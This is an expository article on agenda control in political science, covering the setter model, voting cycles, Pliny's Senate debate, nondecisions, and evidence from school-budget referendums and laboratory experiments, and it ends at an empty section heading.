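# Agenda control: the power of whoever proposes the options

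## Proposing and choosing as two separate powers

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a person or group can accept, refuse or compare. It exists even in small matters, but political scientists have studied it mostly in legislatures, committees and referendums, where someone has to draft the bill, word the question or set the order of the votes before anyone else can decide.

A colleague emails a woman to ask whether she can take over his presentation on Friday. Under his message, the AI assistant in her email program suggests three replies: "Happy to!", "Sure, can you send me the slides?" and "Yes, but I'll need help with the figures." She can click on one, edit one, or ignore all three and write her own. She may be undecided about the job, but all three replies accept it, and she would have to write a refusal herself.

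She alone has the power to choose among the three replies, but the power to propose belongs to whatever produced them. Her click is easy to mistake for the whole decision because it is the visible event.

The *proposer* decides which options come forward; papers on voting usually call this person or group the setter or agenda setter. The *chooser* is the person or group that accepts, refuses or picks. The *menu* is the set of options the chooser sees. The *fallback* is what happens if the chooser refuses everything on the menu (the literature calls it the status quo or the reversion point), and a *veto* is the right to refuse everything and take the fallback. In the email case, the fallback is writing a reply from scratch, which takes a minute or two and is a little awkward, or, on a bad day, leaving the colleague without an answer. The chooser compares every offer with the fallback, so a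 poor fallback makes mediocre offers look good.

A proposer's plainest lever is the content of the offer. Where choosers compare options two at a time, the proposer can also set the order of the comparisons. *Gatekeeping* is the power to keep a matter from coming up at all, as when a committee chair never schedules a bill. And where the chooser sees several options side by side, the proposer also decides which ones appear together, which comes first and what each one is called. These levers overlap in practice. The missing "no" in the email menu concerns which options appear together, but it could just as well be called gatekeeping, though a weak form, since she can still type the word.

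### Positions on a line

Much of the formal theory treats outcomes as points on a line. Suppose a librarian proposes the weekly opening hours of a town library and the council decides. The council's *ideal point*, the outcome it likes best, is 40 hours. The fallback is the current 20 hours, which will continue if the council refuses every proposal.

The council has *single-peaked preferences* if it likes an outcome less the further it lies from 40 hours on either side. It then prefers 30 hours to 20, and 50 to 60. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether it prefers 30 to 55, because those lie on opposite sides of the peak. That also depends on how it weighs an hour too many against an hour too few. If it minds them equally, its *acceptance set*, the outcomes it likes at least as much as the fallback, runs from 20 to 60 hours.

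The outcome depends on whether the council can amend the proposal. Under a *closed rule*, the council can only accept or refuse what the librarian proposes. A librarian who wants long hours can then propose close to 60 and expect the council to accept. The Romer–Rosenthal model of take-it-or-leave-it offers makes this result exact. Under an *open rule*, any councillor can amend the proposal. If the librarian proposes 59, a councillor moves to replace it with 40, the amendment passes, and the librarian gains very little from proposing first. The council's preferences, the fallback and the right to refuse are the same in both cases.

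The woman with the email seems to work under an open rule, since she can edit a draft before sending it. Whether people in her position do edit their drafts is an empirical question, and it matters because a right to amend doesn't affect the outcome if nobody uses it.

### Three voters and two votes

With a group as chooser, the proposer may not even need to control the content of the options. Three housemates have money for one repair. They rank the jobs like this:

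| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | boiler | roof | windows |
| Ben | roof | windows | boiler |
| Cleo | windows | boiler | roof |

Each ranking is sensible, but when the members vote on the jobs two at a time, the boiler beats the roof (Ana and Cleo), the roof beats the windows (Ana and Ben), and the windows beat the boiler (Ben and Cleo). This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever job they choose, two of the three members would prefer a different one.

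Now suppose that the house settles the matter with two votes: one pair first, then the winner against the remaining job. Somebody has to say which pair goes first. If everyone votes sincerely, meaning for the job he or she likes better at each step, the job held back for the second vote always wins. Housemates who vote strategically, with an eye to where the first vote leads, change the results:

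| First vote | Winner then meets | Result, sincere voting | Result, strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiler against roof | windows | windows | roof |
| roof against windows | boiler | boiler | windows |
| windows against boiler | roof | roof | boiler |

In the top row, Ana can see that if the boiler wins the first vote, the windows, which she likes least, will win the second. So she votes for the roof in the first vote, and with Ben's help it wins both rounds. When voters look ahead like this, the person who sets the order can't rely on saving their favourite for last. But each column still contains all three jobs, so that person can get any of them if they know the rankings and correctly guess how the others will vote.

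All of this depends on the cycle. If Cleo instead ranked the jobs windows, roof, boiler, the roof would beat both other jobs and win under every order, whether or not anybody looked ahead. The jobs would then fit on a line, with the roof in the middle, along which all three housemates have single-peaked preferences. No such line exists for the original rankings. Each job is somebody's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, one housemate prefers both ends to it. Policies that differ in several respects seldom fit on a single line, and McKelvey's theorem shows that whoever controls the order in such cases can lead sincere majorities to almost any policy.

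### Pliny and the consul's freedmen

People fought over such procedures long before anyone had worked out the mathematics. The Roman senator Pliny the Younger described one fight in a letter to the lawyer Aristo. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently. An inscription cited by Whitton (2010) in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14* dates the death to June of AD 105. According to Pliny's *To Aristo* (English edition, 1909), nobody knew whether Dexter had killed himself, or his household had killed him, with or without his orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen, who were his former slaves. Pliny moved to acquit them, a second senator to banish them, and a third to execute them.

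The supporters of banishment and of death then sat down on the same side of the house. Pliny reports that they planned to defeat acquittal with their combined votes and then choose between the two penalties themselves. They wanted a two-stage agenda, with acquittal in the first vote. Pliny demanded that the Senate instead count all three parties separately, so that the largest would win.

He asked why, if three judges each favored a different sentence, two who disagreed with each other should join against the third. He pointed to the words with which the consul called a division, which told everyone who held "any other" opinion to go and stand with those who shared it. He also noted that the Senate insisted on splitting a motion that joined two different penalties, and he saw no reason why two parties should combine their proposals when one man could not. To the objection that a separate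 count might let acquittal win, he replied that this was no concern of the people casting the votes, which was a little disingenuous because he had moved the acquittal himself.

Pliny won the procedural argument. The senator who had proposed death expected a separate count and feared its result, so he dropped his motion and joined those who favored banishment. His followers did the same. That left two proposals, one of which passed.

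Pliny never says explicitly which option won, and historians have complained about it. Whitton argues that it was banishment, using invented but plausible shares of 45 per cent for acquittal, 25 for banishment and 30 for death. The translations disagree about how large the party for acquittal was. In Roman Letters' *To Ariston*, another English version of the letter, its supporters outnumber the other two parties put together, while in the 1909 edition they outnumber either of the other two taken separately. The story makes sense only on the 1909 reading, because a party with an outright majority would have won under any method of counting, and the senator who wanted death would have gained nothing by crossing the floor.

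On Whitton's shares, a separate count of three fixed parties acquits the freedmen with 45 per cent. In a straight contest, banishment beats acquittal by 55 to 45, provided that those who wanted death preferred some punishment to none. It also beats death by 70 to 30, provided that those who wanted acquittal preferred exile to execution. So there was probably no cycle in the Senate that day, yet Pliny's way of counting would still have defeated banishment if every senator had stayed with his party. Control over procedure can therefore matter even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

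Pliny's tactic failed to win an acquittal because his opponents anticipated it. It did eliminate the death penalty, which Whitton thinks was a large part of his purpose. It is hard to tell how likely a death sentence had been, because Pliny does not say who would have voted in the second round of his opponents' plan. Banishment would have won if the whole Senate had voted, but death would have won by 30 to 25 if only the senators who favored death or banishment had voted.

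### Matters that never come to a vote

All three sentences were at least put before the assembly. In the middle of the twentieth century, American political scientists turned to the questions that never reach one. E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, printed as *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He repeated the claim in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960), a chapter of his book *The Semi-Sovereign People*, where most later readers have met it.

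Schattschneider argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, but only a few can grow into contests that people organise around. Each conflict divides the same population differently and so produces a different majority. A politician who can shift the fight from one conflict to another therefore changes who wins without changing anybody's mind. Southern conservatives, in one of his examples, used racial antagonism to keep poor whites in line. A conflict can also be suppressed more quietly, by providing no arena for it or no public agency with the power to do anything about it. Schattschneider thought that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out" because every form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others.

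This idea is broader than control of a menu, since it concerns what the contest is about, but it is also looser. Schattschneider began his address by saying that one cannot prove a point of view, and he offered no way to measure how much power defining the alternatives carries in a given case.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz brought the idea into a dispute about method. Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists kept finding that power was spread widely. The leading work on the political scientists' side was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl roughly measured people's influence by how often they succeeded in initiating a policy or vetoing someone else's. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that this test captures only one face of power. People also exercise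 power by sustaining the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view, and when this works best, there is no decision for a researcher to study.

New Haven's Citizens Action Commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl concluded from this that it had next to no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the same record would also fit a commission so powerful that the mayor never sent it anything it might oppose. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill in judging what the commission would support. Counting vetoes therefore can't show whether an unused veto is worthless or has already shaped the proposals. Bachrach and Baratz added that people who dominate in this way may not be aware of it if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. The definition of a proposer doesn't require a plan or an intention either.

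Decisions that nobody took are hard to study. Dahl had already insisted that claims about hidden elites be tested against concrete cases. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, later objected that "nondecision", the name Bachrach and Baratz came to use, had never become a useful analytic tool, that its terms were confused, and that an ordinary study of decisions could do everything the concept required. The complaint about confusion has force, because the term covers both a chair who buries a bill and a town where nobody thinks of raising the subject, and only the first case has an identifiable proposer.

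Formal models get around part of this by specifying in advance who proposes, what the fallback is, what the chooser wants and what the rules allow. The outcome can then be compared with the one the chooser would have picked from all the available options. The gap is a measure of the power that comes with proposing. It can be zero, for example when the proposer wants exactly what the chooser wants and knows what that is.

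In such a model, a veto protects a single chooser from any outcome she likes less than the fallback, provided she understands the offer, knows the fallback and can refuse without penalty. A group's veto guarantees less because the majority controls it, and outvoted members may end up with something they like less than the fallback. In both cases, the outcome can still be far from the chooser's ideal point. The council that wanted 40 hours had a full veto and could have ended up with 59. How far a proposer can move the outcome from the chooser's ideal depends on what he knows about the chooser, whether anyone else can make or amend proposals, and what penalty a refusal carries.

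## The take-it-or-leave-it offer: the Romer–Rosenthal model

The simplest form of agenda control is a single offer that the chooser can only accept or refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer can get from such an offer when he knows exactly what the chooser wants. They had in mind American school budgets, which voters in many places must approve by referendum. Economists have since applied the model to presidents who veto bills, shareholders who vote on a board's plans and organisations that hire from a search committee's suggestions.

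### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

The model grew out of a theory of government bureaus. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get, because his salary, reputation, power and patronage grow with it. The bureau promises the legislature a year's output in exchange for a year's budget, rather than charging by the unit as a shop does. Niskanen credited the economist Gordon Tullock with the insight that this arrangement gives the bureau the power of a monopolist who can make an all-or-nothing offer.

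In his worked example, the first unit of output is worth about 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The average cost of a unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with each unit. Competing firms would produce 100 units, which are worth 15,000 to the public and cost it 10,000, so it gains 5,000. The bureau produces 167 units for a budget of 19,444, which is exactly what they are worth, so the public gains nothing compared with having no bureau. The extra 67 units cost 5,000 more than they are worth, which cancels the gain from the first 100, even though the bureau's budget only just covers its costs and it wastes no money in the ordinary sense.

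Niskanen built a general theory on this idea in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) and concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that in his formal model the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau pick, although in real budgeting the legislature decides last. Late in the book, Niskanen explains that legislators who especially like a bureau's services sit on the committee that oversees it. The committee puts one budget to the whole legislature, which approves anything it likes even slightly better than nothing. Miller and Moe doubted that such committees are the norm, because studies of budgeting had often found appropriations committees to be frugal.

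Romer and Rosenthal kept Niskanen's budget-maximiser and all-or-nothing offer but applied them to school referendums, where it is clear who proposes and who decides. They also let the fallback vary, whereas Niskanen's legislature always had to choose between the proposed budget and zero. Their proposer needn't be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe the town needs better schools.

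The usual theory of elections predicted a moderate budget, because two candidates competing for votes would both move towards the ideal budget of the median voter. As many voters want to spend more than she does as want to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal answered that when only one body can propose, the median voter can't hold out for her ideal budget, because nobody will offer it.

### Deriving the outcome

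Suppose that a superintendent proposes a budget and, for now, that a mayor alone must approve it. Let *m* be the mayor's ideal point, *p* the superintendent's, and *q* the fallback, with *p* above *m*. The mayor's losses are symmetric, so she minds a budget that is 10 too high as much as one that is 10 too low.

She will then accept any budget that is no further from *m* than *q* is. If *q* lies below *m*, the highest budget she will accept is *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. If *q* lies above *m*, the same expression gives the lowest budget she will accept. Her acceptance set therefore always runs between *q* and 2*m* − *q*, with *m* in the middle. The superintendent proposes whichever budget in that set he likes best, and this depends on where the fallback lies:

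- If *q* is below *m*, he wants to go up to *p* but can't go higher than 2*m* − *q*. The outcome is the smaller of the two.
- If *q* is between *m* and *p*, every other budget that the mayor would accept is lower than *q* and so further from what he wants. He proposes no change, and *q* stays.
- If *q* is above *p*, both of them want a cut. He proposes *p*, which is closer to her ideal point than *q* is, and she accepts.

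A pure budget-maximiser never wants a cut, so the last case doesn't arise for him. Romer and Rosenthal started with such a proposer and then gave him an ideal point. This changed little, except that he proposes his ideal budget when voters would approve a larger one.

In all three cases, the outcome is *m* plus the smaller of two distances, from *m* to *q* and from *m* to *p*. The proposer can overshoot the chooser's ideal point by as much as the fallback misses it on either side, and he stops earlier only if he reaches his own ideal point first.

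Now let the mayor's ideal budget be 100 and the superintendent's 180, in tens of thousands of dollars.

| Fallback | Mayor accepts | Outcome | Fallback's distance from 100 | Outcome's distance from 100 | Mayor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 200 | 180 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 to 160 | 160 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 to 110 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 to 120 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
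| 200 | 0 to 200 | 180 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

With a fallback of 40, the mayor exchanges a budget that is 60 too low for one that is 60 too high. She gains nothing, while the superintendent, who would have been 140 short of his ideal point, ends up only 20 short. (She accepts although she is indifferent, a convention that Romer and Rosenthal adopt for their voters. A superintendent who didn't want to rely on it could offer 159.)

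With a fallback of zero, she gains 20 only because he wants no more than 180. If his ideal point had been 250, he would have proposed 200 and she would have gained nothing.

### What the veto guarantees

The veto guarantees only that the mayor does no worse than she would under the fallback. For every fallback from 20 to 180, she ends up exactly as well off as if she had refused the offer.

Her position has a different weakness when the fallback is 120. She would like a cut to 100, but only the superintendent can propose one, and he prefers to keep the budget at 120. Her veto doesn't help because there is no proposal to reject.

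Romer and Rosenthal gave an example in which an electorate approves more spending than any voter wants. A highway department that likes to spend asks three voters to approve a new bridge, which would require demolishing the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a plan so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one. At least two of them still vote for it because the only alternative is keeping the old bridge.

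### A worse fallback, a stronger proposer

In the same example, the fallback determines the proposer's power. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever the state of the old one, provided replacing it was worthwhile at all.

In the mayor's case, for any fallback between 20 and 100, lowering the fallback by 1 raises the final budget by 1. At a fallback of 20, the superintendent gets his ideal budget of 180, and a lower fallback gives him nothing more. The final budget depends on how far the fallback lies from the mayor's ideal point. A fallback of 160 is as bad for her as one of 40, and both lead to a budget of 160.

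The superintendent can get the 180 he wants, even though the fallback budget of zero would hurt him far more than it would hurt the mayor. In ordinary haggling, the side with more to lose from a breakdown tends to get worse terms. Here the mayor can't exploit his fear of a breakdown, because she can't make a counter-offer and he knows she will accept 180 rather than get nothing.

This leads to a conclusion that Romer and Rosenthal called seemingly perverse, which is that voters may do better if an official can levy some taxes without asking them. Suppose that the superintendent may spend 90 on his own authority and needs approval only for more. The final budget is then 110. If a reform requires him to get approval for every dollar, the fallback drops to zero and the budget rises to 180. That leaves voters much worse off, even though they can now veto the whole budget.

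Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to "zero-base budgeting". A 1976 bill in Congress would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years and justified from zero, to eliminate outdated ones. They warned that the threat of a zero budget could help an agency whose work a majority wanted to continue, though they acknowledged that this went beyond their formal results. It also depends on the agency or its allies controlling the proposals, and on legislators being too busy to review them carefully. The threat does not strengthen the agency's position if most legislators would be happy to see the programme end.

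State law let each Oregon school district spend a certain sum without a vote, and this sum served as its fallback, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. It grew by about 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. A district that had spent little in 1916 could have a fallback of zero half a century later. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that such districts would spend more than similar districts with a large base, and they and others later tested this. Oregon later raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this change sharply limited proposers' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

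### Longer menus

Suppose the fallback is 40 and the mayor tries to protect herself by insisting on five budgets to choose from. The superintendent can offer 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180. The best of these for her is 160, which is what she would have got from a single offer. He leaves out 120 because she would take it.

Adding options can therefore leave the outcome unchanged, as long as the proposer chooses all of them and knows what the voter will accept. The voter would benefit if someone else could add an option, or if a rule required the proposer to include a budget near her ideal point. The number of options is thus a poor measure of the proposer's power.

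Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) show in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that a proposer who is unsure what the chooser wants may benefit from offering a range of options, because this lowers the risk of a veto. When the proposer does know, their benchmark is the Romer–Rosenthal result on a different scale, with the fallback at 0 and the proposer's ideal point at 1. A chooser whose ideal point is below ½ gets an offer that leaves her indifferent between it and the fallback, and one whose ideal point is ½ or higher gets an offer of 1. On this scale, the mayor with a fallback of 40 has an ideal point of about 0.43, so the proposer gets about 0.86, which is again a budget of 160.

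They also ask why a chooser who knows what she wants should depend on a proposer. She may lack the time or skill to find the options herself, as when a manager relies on a search committee for candidates. Or she may have no access to them, as when a salesperson tells a customer that something is out of stock.

### Why the median voter can stand in for a group

Now suppose five voters replace the mayor, with ideal budgets of 60, 80, 100, 130 and 170. The fallback is 40, and a proposal needs three votes. If losses are symmetric, a voter prefers a proposal above 40 to the fallback when her ideal budget is above the midpoint between them. For a proposal of 160, the midpoint is 100. The voters at 130 and 170 support it, and the voter at 100 is indifferent and accepts, so it passes. A proposal of 162 raises the midpoint to 101, so the voter at 100 rejects it and it fails.

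A proposal above the fallback therefore passes exactly when the median voter accepts it. The superintendent needs to know only that voter's ideal point, and the formula for one chooser works for the group with *m* as the median ideal point.

The veto protected the mayor, but now only the median voter has that protection. The voter at 60 would have been 20 away from her ideal point under the fallback and is 100 away under the budget of 160. For the voter at 80, the distance rises from 40 to 80. Both voted no, and both are worse off than if the proposal had failed.

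Romer and Rosenthal warned against relying on the median voter too readily. Suppose that the voter at 130 minds overspending four times as much as underspending. The fallback leaves her 90 short of her ideal point, so she will accept at most 22.5 above it, or 152.5. The superintendent can no longer pass 160, because only the voters at 100 and 170 would support it. He has to come down to 152.5, and the voter who sets that limit wants more spending than the median voter does. In their bridge example, the deciding voter changes four times as the old bridge gets better.

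The same asymmetry affects what a single chooser will accept. If the mayor minded overspending twice as much as underspending, then with a fallback of 40 she would accept no more than 130. If she minded overspending half as much as underspending, she would accept up to 220, and the superintendent would get his 180. A worse fallback still lets the proposer go further, but the limit is 2*m* − *q* only if she minds overspending and underspending equally.

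Romer and Rosenthal also saw an advantage in having a single proposer. In the bridge example, if anyone can propose a plan, majorities may cycle among the plans and the old bridge without ever settling on one. A proposer with a monopoly always produces a decision, although it may be costly for the voters.

### Two issues and one chooser

Suppose the mayor must approve spending on roads as well as schools. Each budget is now a point on a plane, with school spending on one axis and road spending on the other. If she judges budgets by their straight-line distance from her ideal point, her acceptance set is a disc centred on that point, with the fallback on its edge. The superintendent gets his ideal point if it lies inside the disc. Otherwise he picks the point of the disc nearest to it, which lies on the line between her ideal point and his.

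With two issues, the outcome still misses the chooser's ideal by as much as the fallback does, or by less if the proposer reaches his own ideal point first. But the superintendent can now use a shortage on one issue to get an excess on the other. Suppose the mayor wants 100 for schools and 100 for roads, and the fallback gives schools 100 and roads only 40. The superintendent wants 180 for schools and agrees with her about roads. If he could propose only a school budget, he could not get more than 100, because the fallback already gives the mayor her ideal school budget. If he can propose both budgets together, he offers 160 for schools and 100 for roads. She accepts because this package is no further from her ideal point than the fallback, which is also 60 away.

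Stalemate also becomes rarer with a second issue. With one issue, nothing changes if the fallback lies anywhere between the two ideal points, which can be a wide range. With two issues, nothing changes only if the fallback lies exactly on the straight line between those points. If it lies even slightly to one side, some other budget is better for both the mayor and the superintendent, and the proposer can choose one that gives the other almost none of the gain. When a group decides on the offer, a second issue also means that there is usually no median voter and majorities can cycle.

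The basic reasoning applies even when policies aren't arranged on a line or a plane. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, separate the feasible policies that benefit both sides from those that benefit only the proposer. A chooser who can judge every proposal approves only policies that benefit her, so the proposer offers whichever of those he likes best. Having more feasible policies then makes agreement more likely, but the proposer still decides which one she sees.

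### What the result depends on

Rosenthal (1990) writes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Four of the model's assumptions matter most for the mayor's 160.

The proposer makes *one offer*. If the superintendent could make another offer after a refusal, he would rather propose 120 than live with 40. A mayor who foresaw this would refuse 160 and wait. Real vetoes often invite a second offer, as when President Obama sent a bill back to Congress and promised to sign it once Congress had dealt with his concerns. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, went on to study sequences of elections. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, find that repeated offers can eliminate most of the proposer's advantage in some cases and leave it intact in others.

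Voters also cannot *amend* the proposal or offer a rival one. Under an open rule, the superintendent would lose his advantage, as the librarian did. Romer and Rosenthal compared the proposer to a firm protected by barriers to entry. People who want lower spending have good reason to organise and break the monopoly, but organising may cost them more than they would save.

The third assumption is *known preferences*. The superintendent can aim for exactly 160 only if he knows that the mayor's ideal point is 100. If it is really 95, she will reject anything above 150, including his 160, and he will be left with 40. If he instead offers 150 and she would have accepted 160, he loses only 10. A proposer who is unsure therefore has reason to ask for less.

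The chooser also has to know the fallback. A mayor who thinks it is 20 when it is really 40 will accept 180, even though 180 is further from her ideal point than 40. The veto protects her only against outcomes worse than the fallback she believes in. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, suspected that Oregon voters made this mistake, because they seemed to overlook state grants their schools would have received even after a no vote.

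Finally, refusal must have *credible finality*, meaning that the fallback has to take effect and the chooser has to believe that it will. If the mayor expects the state to step in and raise a failed budget to 90, then 90 is her fallback and she will refuse anything above 110, even if the legal fallback is 40. In Oregon, the state constitution set the fallback, so superintendents couldn't alter it, and in many districts it was too low to run the schools. Failed votes closed schools for several months in some districts. Ladha and colleagues observed that such closures were very rare, as the model would predict, but showed voters that the threat was real.

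## Tests of the setter model in referendums and laboratories

Oregon's school referendums came close to the conditions of the setter model, since school administrators wrote the proposals and state law fixed the fallback.

The median-voter theory predicts that a district's school budget depends on the median voter's income, her share of the tax and her number of schoolchildren, but not on the fallback. She would treat a state grant like a small pay rise, spending a little of it on schools and taking the rest as lower local taxes. The setter model predicts that districts with a poor fallback spend more, and that votes are close because the proposer asks for as much as he can get. In the earlier example, the five voters have ideal budgets of 60, 80, 100, 130 and 170, and the fallback is 40. A budget of 100, the median voter's ideal, would win four votes, while the superintendent's 160 wins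 only three.

### Oregon in 1971

Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. The average district first asked for $957 per pupil. If voters refused, it could fall back on $258 from local sources and $229 from the state. The researchers predicted each proposal from the income, tax and family figures that the median-voter theory uses, and then added the fallback as a predictor. Two 1982 papers that Romer and Rosenthal co-wrote had already found that such equations fit significantly better when they included the fallback.

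The fallback mattered most where it was too low to open the schools. A district that can't open its schools on $200 per pupil can't open them on $50 either, so voters face the same threat of closure at both levels. Ladha and colleagues estimated the minimum needed to open the schools at $211 per pupil, with a standard error of about $39. Districts with fallbacks just below this threshold asked for 14 per cent more than similar districts just above it.

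By the researchers' estimates, voters thought the average budget was about $734, because they overlooked state money. Fourteen per cent of that is $105, roughly half of what the exact model predicts. In that model, a fallback that drops from $211 to nothing adds $211 to the budget. The comparison is rough, since it treats a closed school as a budget of zero.

Above the threshold, the exact model does worse. A fallback that was 10 per cent higher was associated with a proposal almost 2 per cent higher, whereas the formula predicts a lower one. Romer and Rosenthal had shown that the effect could go either way if the proposer can't predict who will turn out. A generous fallback may also be a sign that a district's residents have long favoured spending on schools. Comparing districts in a single year can't show which explanation is right.

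State grants raised school spending dollar for dollar, with no reduction in local taxes. Ladha and colleagues concluded that voters acted as if 97 per cent of the grant didn't exist. This helped administrators because voters approved a local budget without noticing the grant money on top of it, and some feared a closure that the grant would have prevented. But nobody had asked voters what they knew. The researchers inferred voters' ignorance from the spending figures, and anything else that kept grants from replacing local taxes could have produced similar figures.

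The votes were close, as the setter model predicts. The average first proposal won 53.5 per cent of the vote, and the researchers estimated that asking for $50 more per pupil would have cut that to 44.6 per cent. Yet 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote, which would not happen if proposers knew exactly what voters would accept.

Most of those 42 districts proposed nearly the same budget again. Sixteen changed nothing, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2 per cent. Even so, 25 budgets passed on the second try and the rest by the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suspected that a first defeat brought worried parents to the polls, and that some opponents changed sides as closure came nearer. They cited a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the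 second time.

The threat could also fail. In 1985, the school district of Sandy, Oregon, trimmed its budget and warned that schools would close unless voters approved a tax costing the average homeowner $14 more. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the tax lost by 35 votes and the schools closed three days later. The district was soon preparing for a fourth vote.

### When the rules change

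A better test follows the same places through a change in the rules. In November 2000, California voters passed Proposition 39, which lowered the share of votes needed to approve a school construction bond from two-thirds to 55 per cent. If a budget needed four of the five voters in the example, the voter at 80 would decide, and the superintendent could get no more than 120. When it needs only three, he can get 160. But if he wanted 100, he would propose 100 under either rule. So if proposals grow when the requirement falls, that is a sign that officials want more than voters do.

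Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, used 4,520 local tax measures from 1995 to 2016 to compare school and community college districts with cities and counties, whose requirements stayed the same. The affected districts proposed bonds no more often than before, but the amount they asked for grew by 59 per cent relative to the other governments, and the amount voters approved more than doubled.

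The districts didn't take full advantage of the lower requirement. It had fallen by almost 12 percentage points, but support for their bonds fell by only 7 to 8 points relative to other measures. Before the change, the median bond won about 70 per cent of the vote, some 3 points more than it needed. Afterwards it won about 64 per cent, 9 points more than it needed. This fits Grosz and Milton's model, in which an official who wants more than voters do, but can't be sure how they will vote, responds to a lower requirement by asking for more while keeping a larger margin in case support falls short.

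The lower requirement came with other new rules, however. Milyo (2025), commenting on a later study of the same reform, pointed out that districts using the lower requirement had to list their projects, accept audits and a cap on the tax rate, and hold the vote at a regular election. Different people vote at regular elections than at special ones, and regular-election voters may follow endorsements rather than read the measure. The cap should have made proposals smaller, so it can't explain the growth, but a different electorate might explain some of it.

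That later study, *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025), covers 7,511 bond votes in eight states. From ballot texts and results, the researchers estimate that voters prefer new classrooms, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities. A district may therefore use its control of the agenda to change what the money buys as well as how much it spends. These estimates don't test the setter model independently, because the researchers assume that districts set the agenda. They also estimate that California pupils' achievement would have grown 19 per cent less without the reform, so a proposer who secures more spending than voters would have chosen isn't necessarily wasting the money.

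Oregon raised the fallback, the amount a school district could spend if voters rejected its levy, to at least the previous year's spending. In May 1987, 55.5 per cent of voters approved this safety net, as it became known, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 37 districts had used it by late September after losing votes. About 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to win a new levy every year in the late 1980s, according to Education Week (1989).

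This is the most direct test of the model, because the state did not change who had the power to propose. Corcoran and colleagues found a loss of leverage, as the model predicts.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Researchers have to infer what voters and officials want in a referendum, but in a laboratory they can pay people according to the outcome, so they know which options each person should prefer. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested Niskanen's assumption that a bureau with a monopoly on proposals can pick its favourite among the options voters prefer to the fallback. Their monopolists could bargain with the voting group but couldn't impose that favourite. The result agrees with Miller and Moe's earlier argument that a bureau and a legislature can strike a range of bargains, and that a budget-maximising bureau doesn't always produce too much.

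If choosers turn down small gains because they expect a better offer or resent the one they got, the proposer has to negotiate. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, used three-person committees to test whether a rival proposer also helps choosers, and concluded that simply duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough.

The ultimatum game reduces the same situation to two people and a sum of money. One person proposes how to split ten dollars, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. In the setter model's terms, the fallback is zero and the proposer's ideal point is all ten dollars, so he should offer one cent and she should accept. People rarely behave this way. Werner Güth and his colleagues published the first experiment in 1982. In the many experiments since, proposers have typically offered around 40 per cent, and responders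 have refused offers below 20 per cent roughly half the time.

A responder who turns down two dollars gives up money to avoid an unequal split or to punish the proposer. Punishment seems to be part of the motive, because people accept low offers more readily when chance picks the split. When experimenters remove the right to refuse, proposers give much less, though many still give something. Fear of refusal therefore explains a good part of the usual 40 per cent offer, and a sense of fairness explains some of the rest.

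It's unclear how far the ultimatum game results apply to school budget votes. Both players in the game can see what an even split would be, whereas a voter can't easily tell what a superintendent gains from another $100 per pupil. On the other hand, a single vote among thousands almost never decides the result, so an angry voter can vote no with little risk that her vote will close the schools.

People don't always punish a proposer much, even when they notice him exploiting his position. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a series of proposals in an order chosen by a chair. Chairs used the order to their own advantage, but members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

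### Why proposers ask for less

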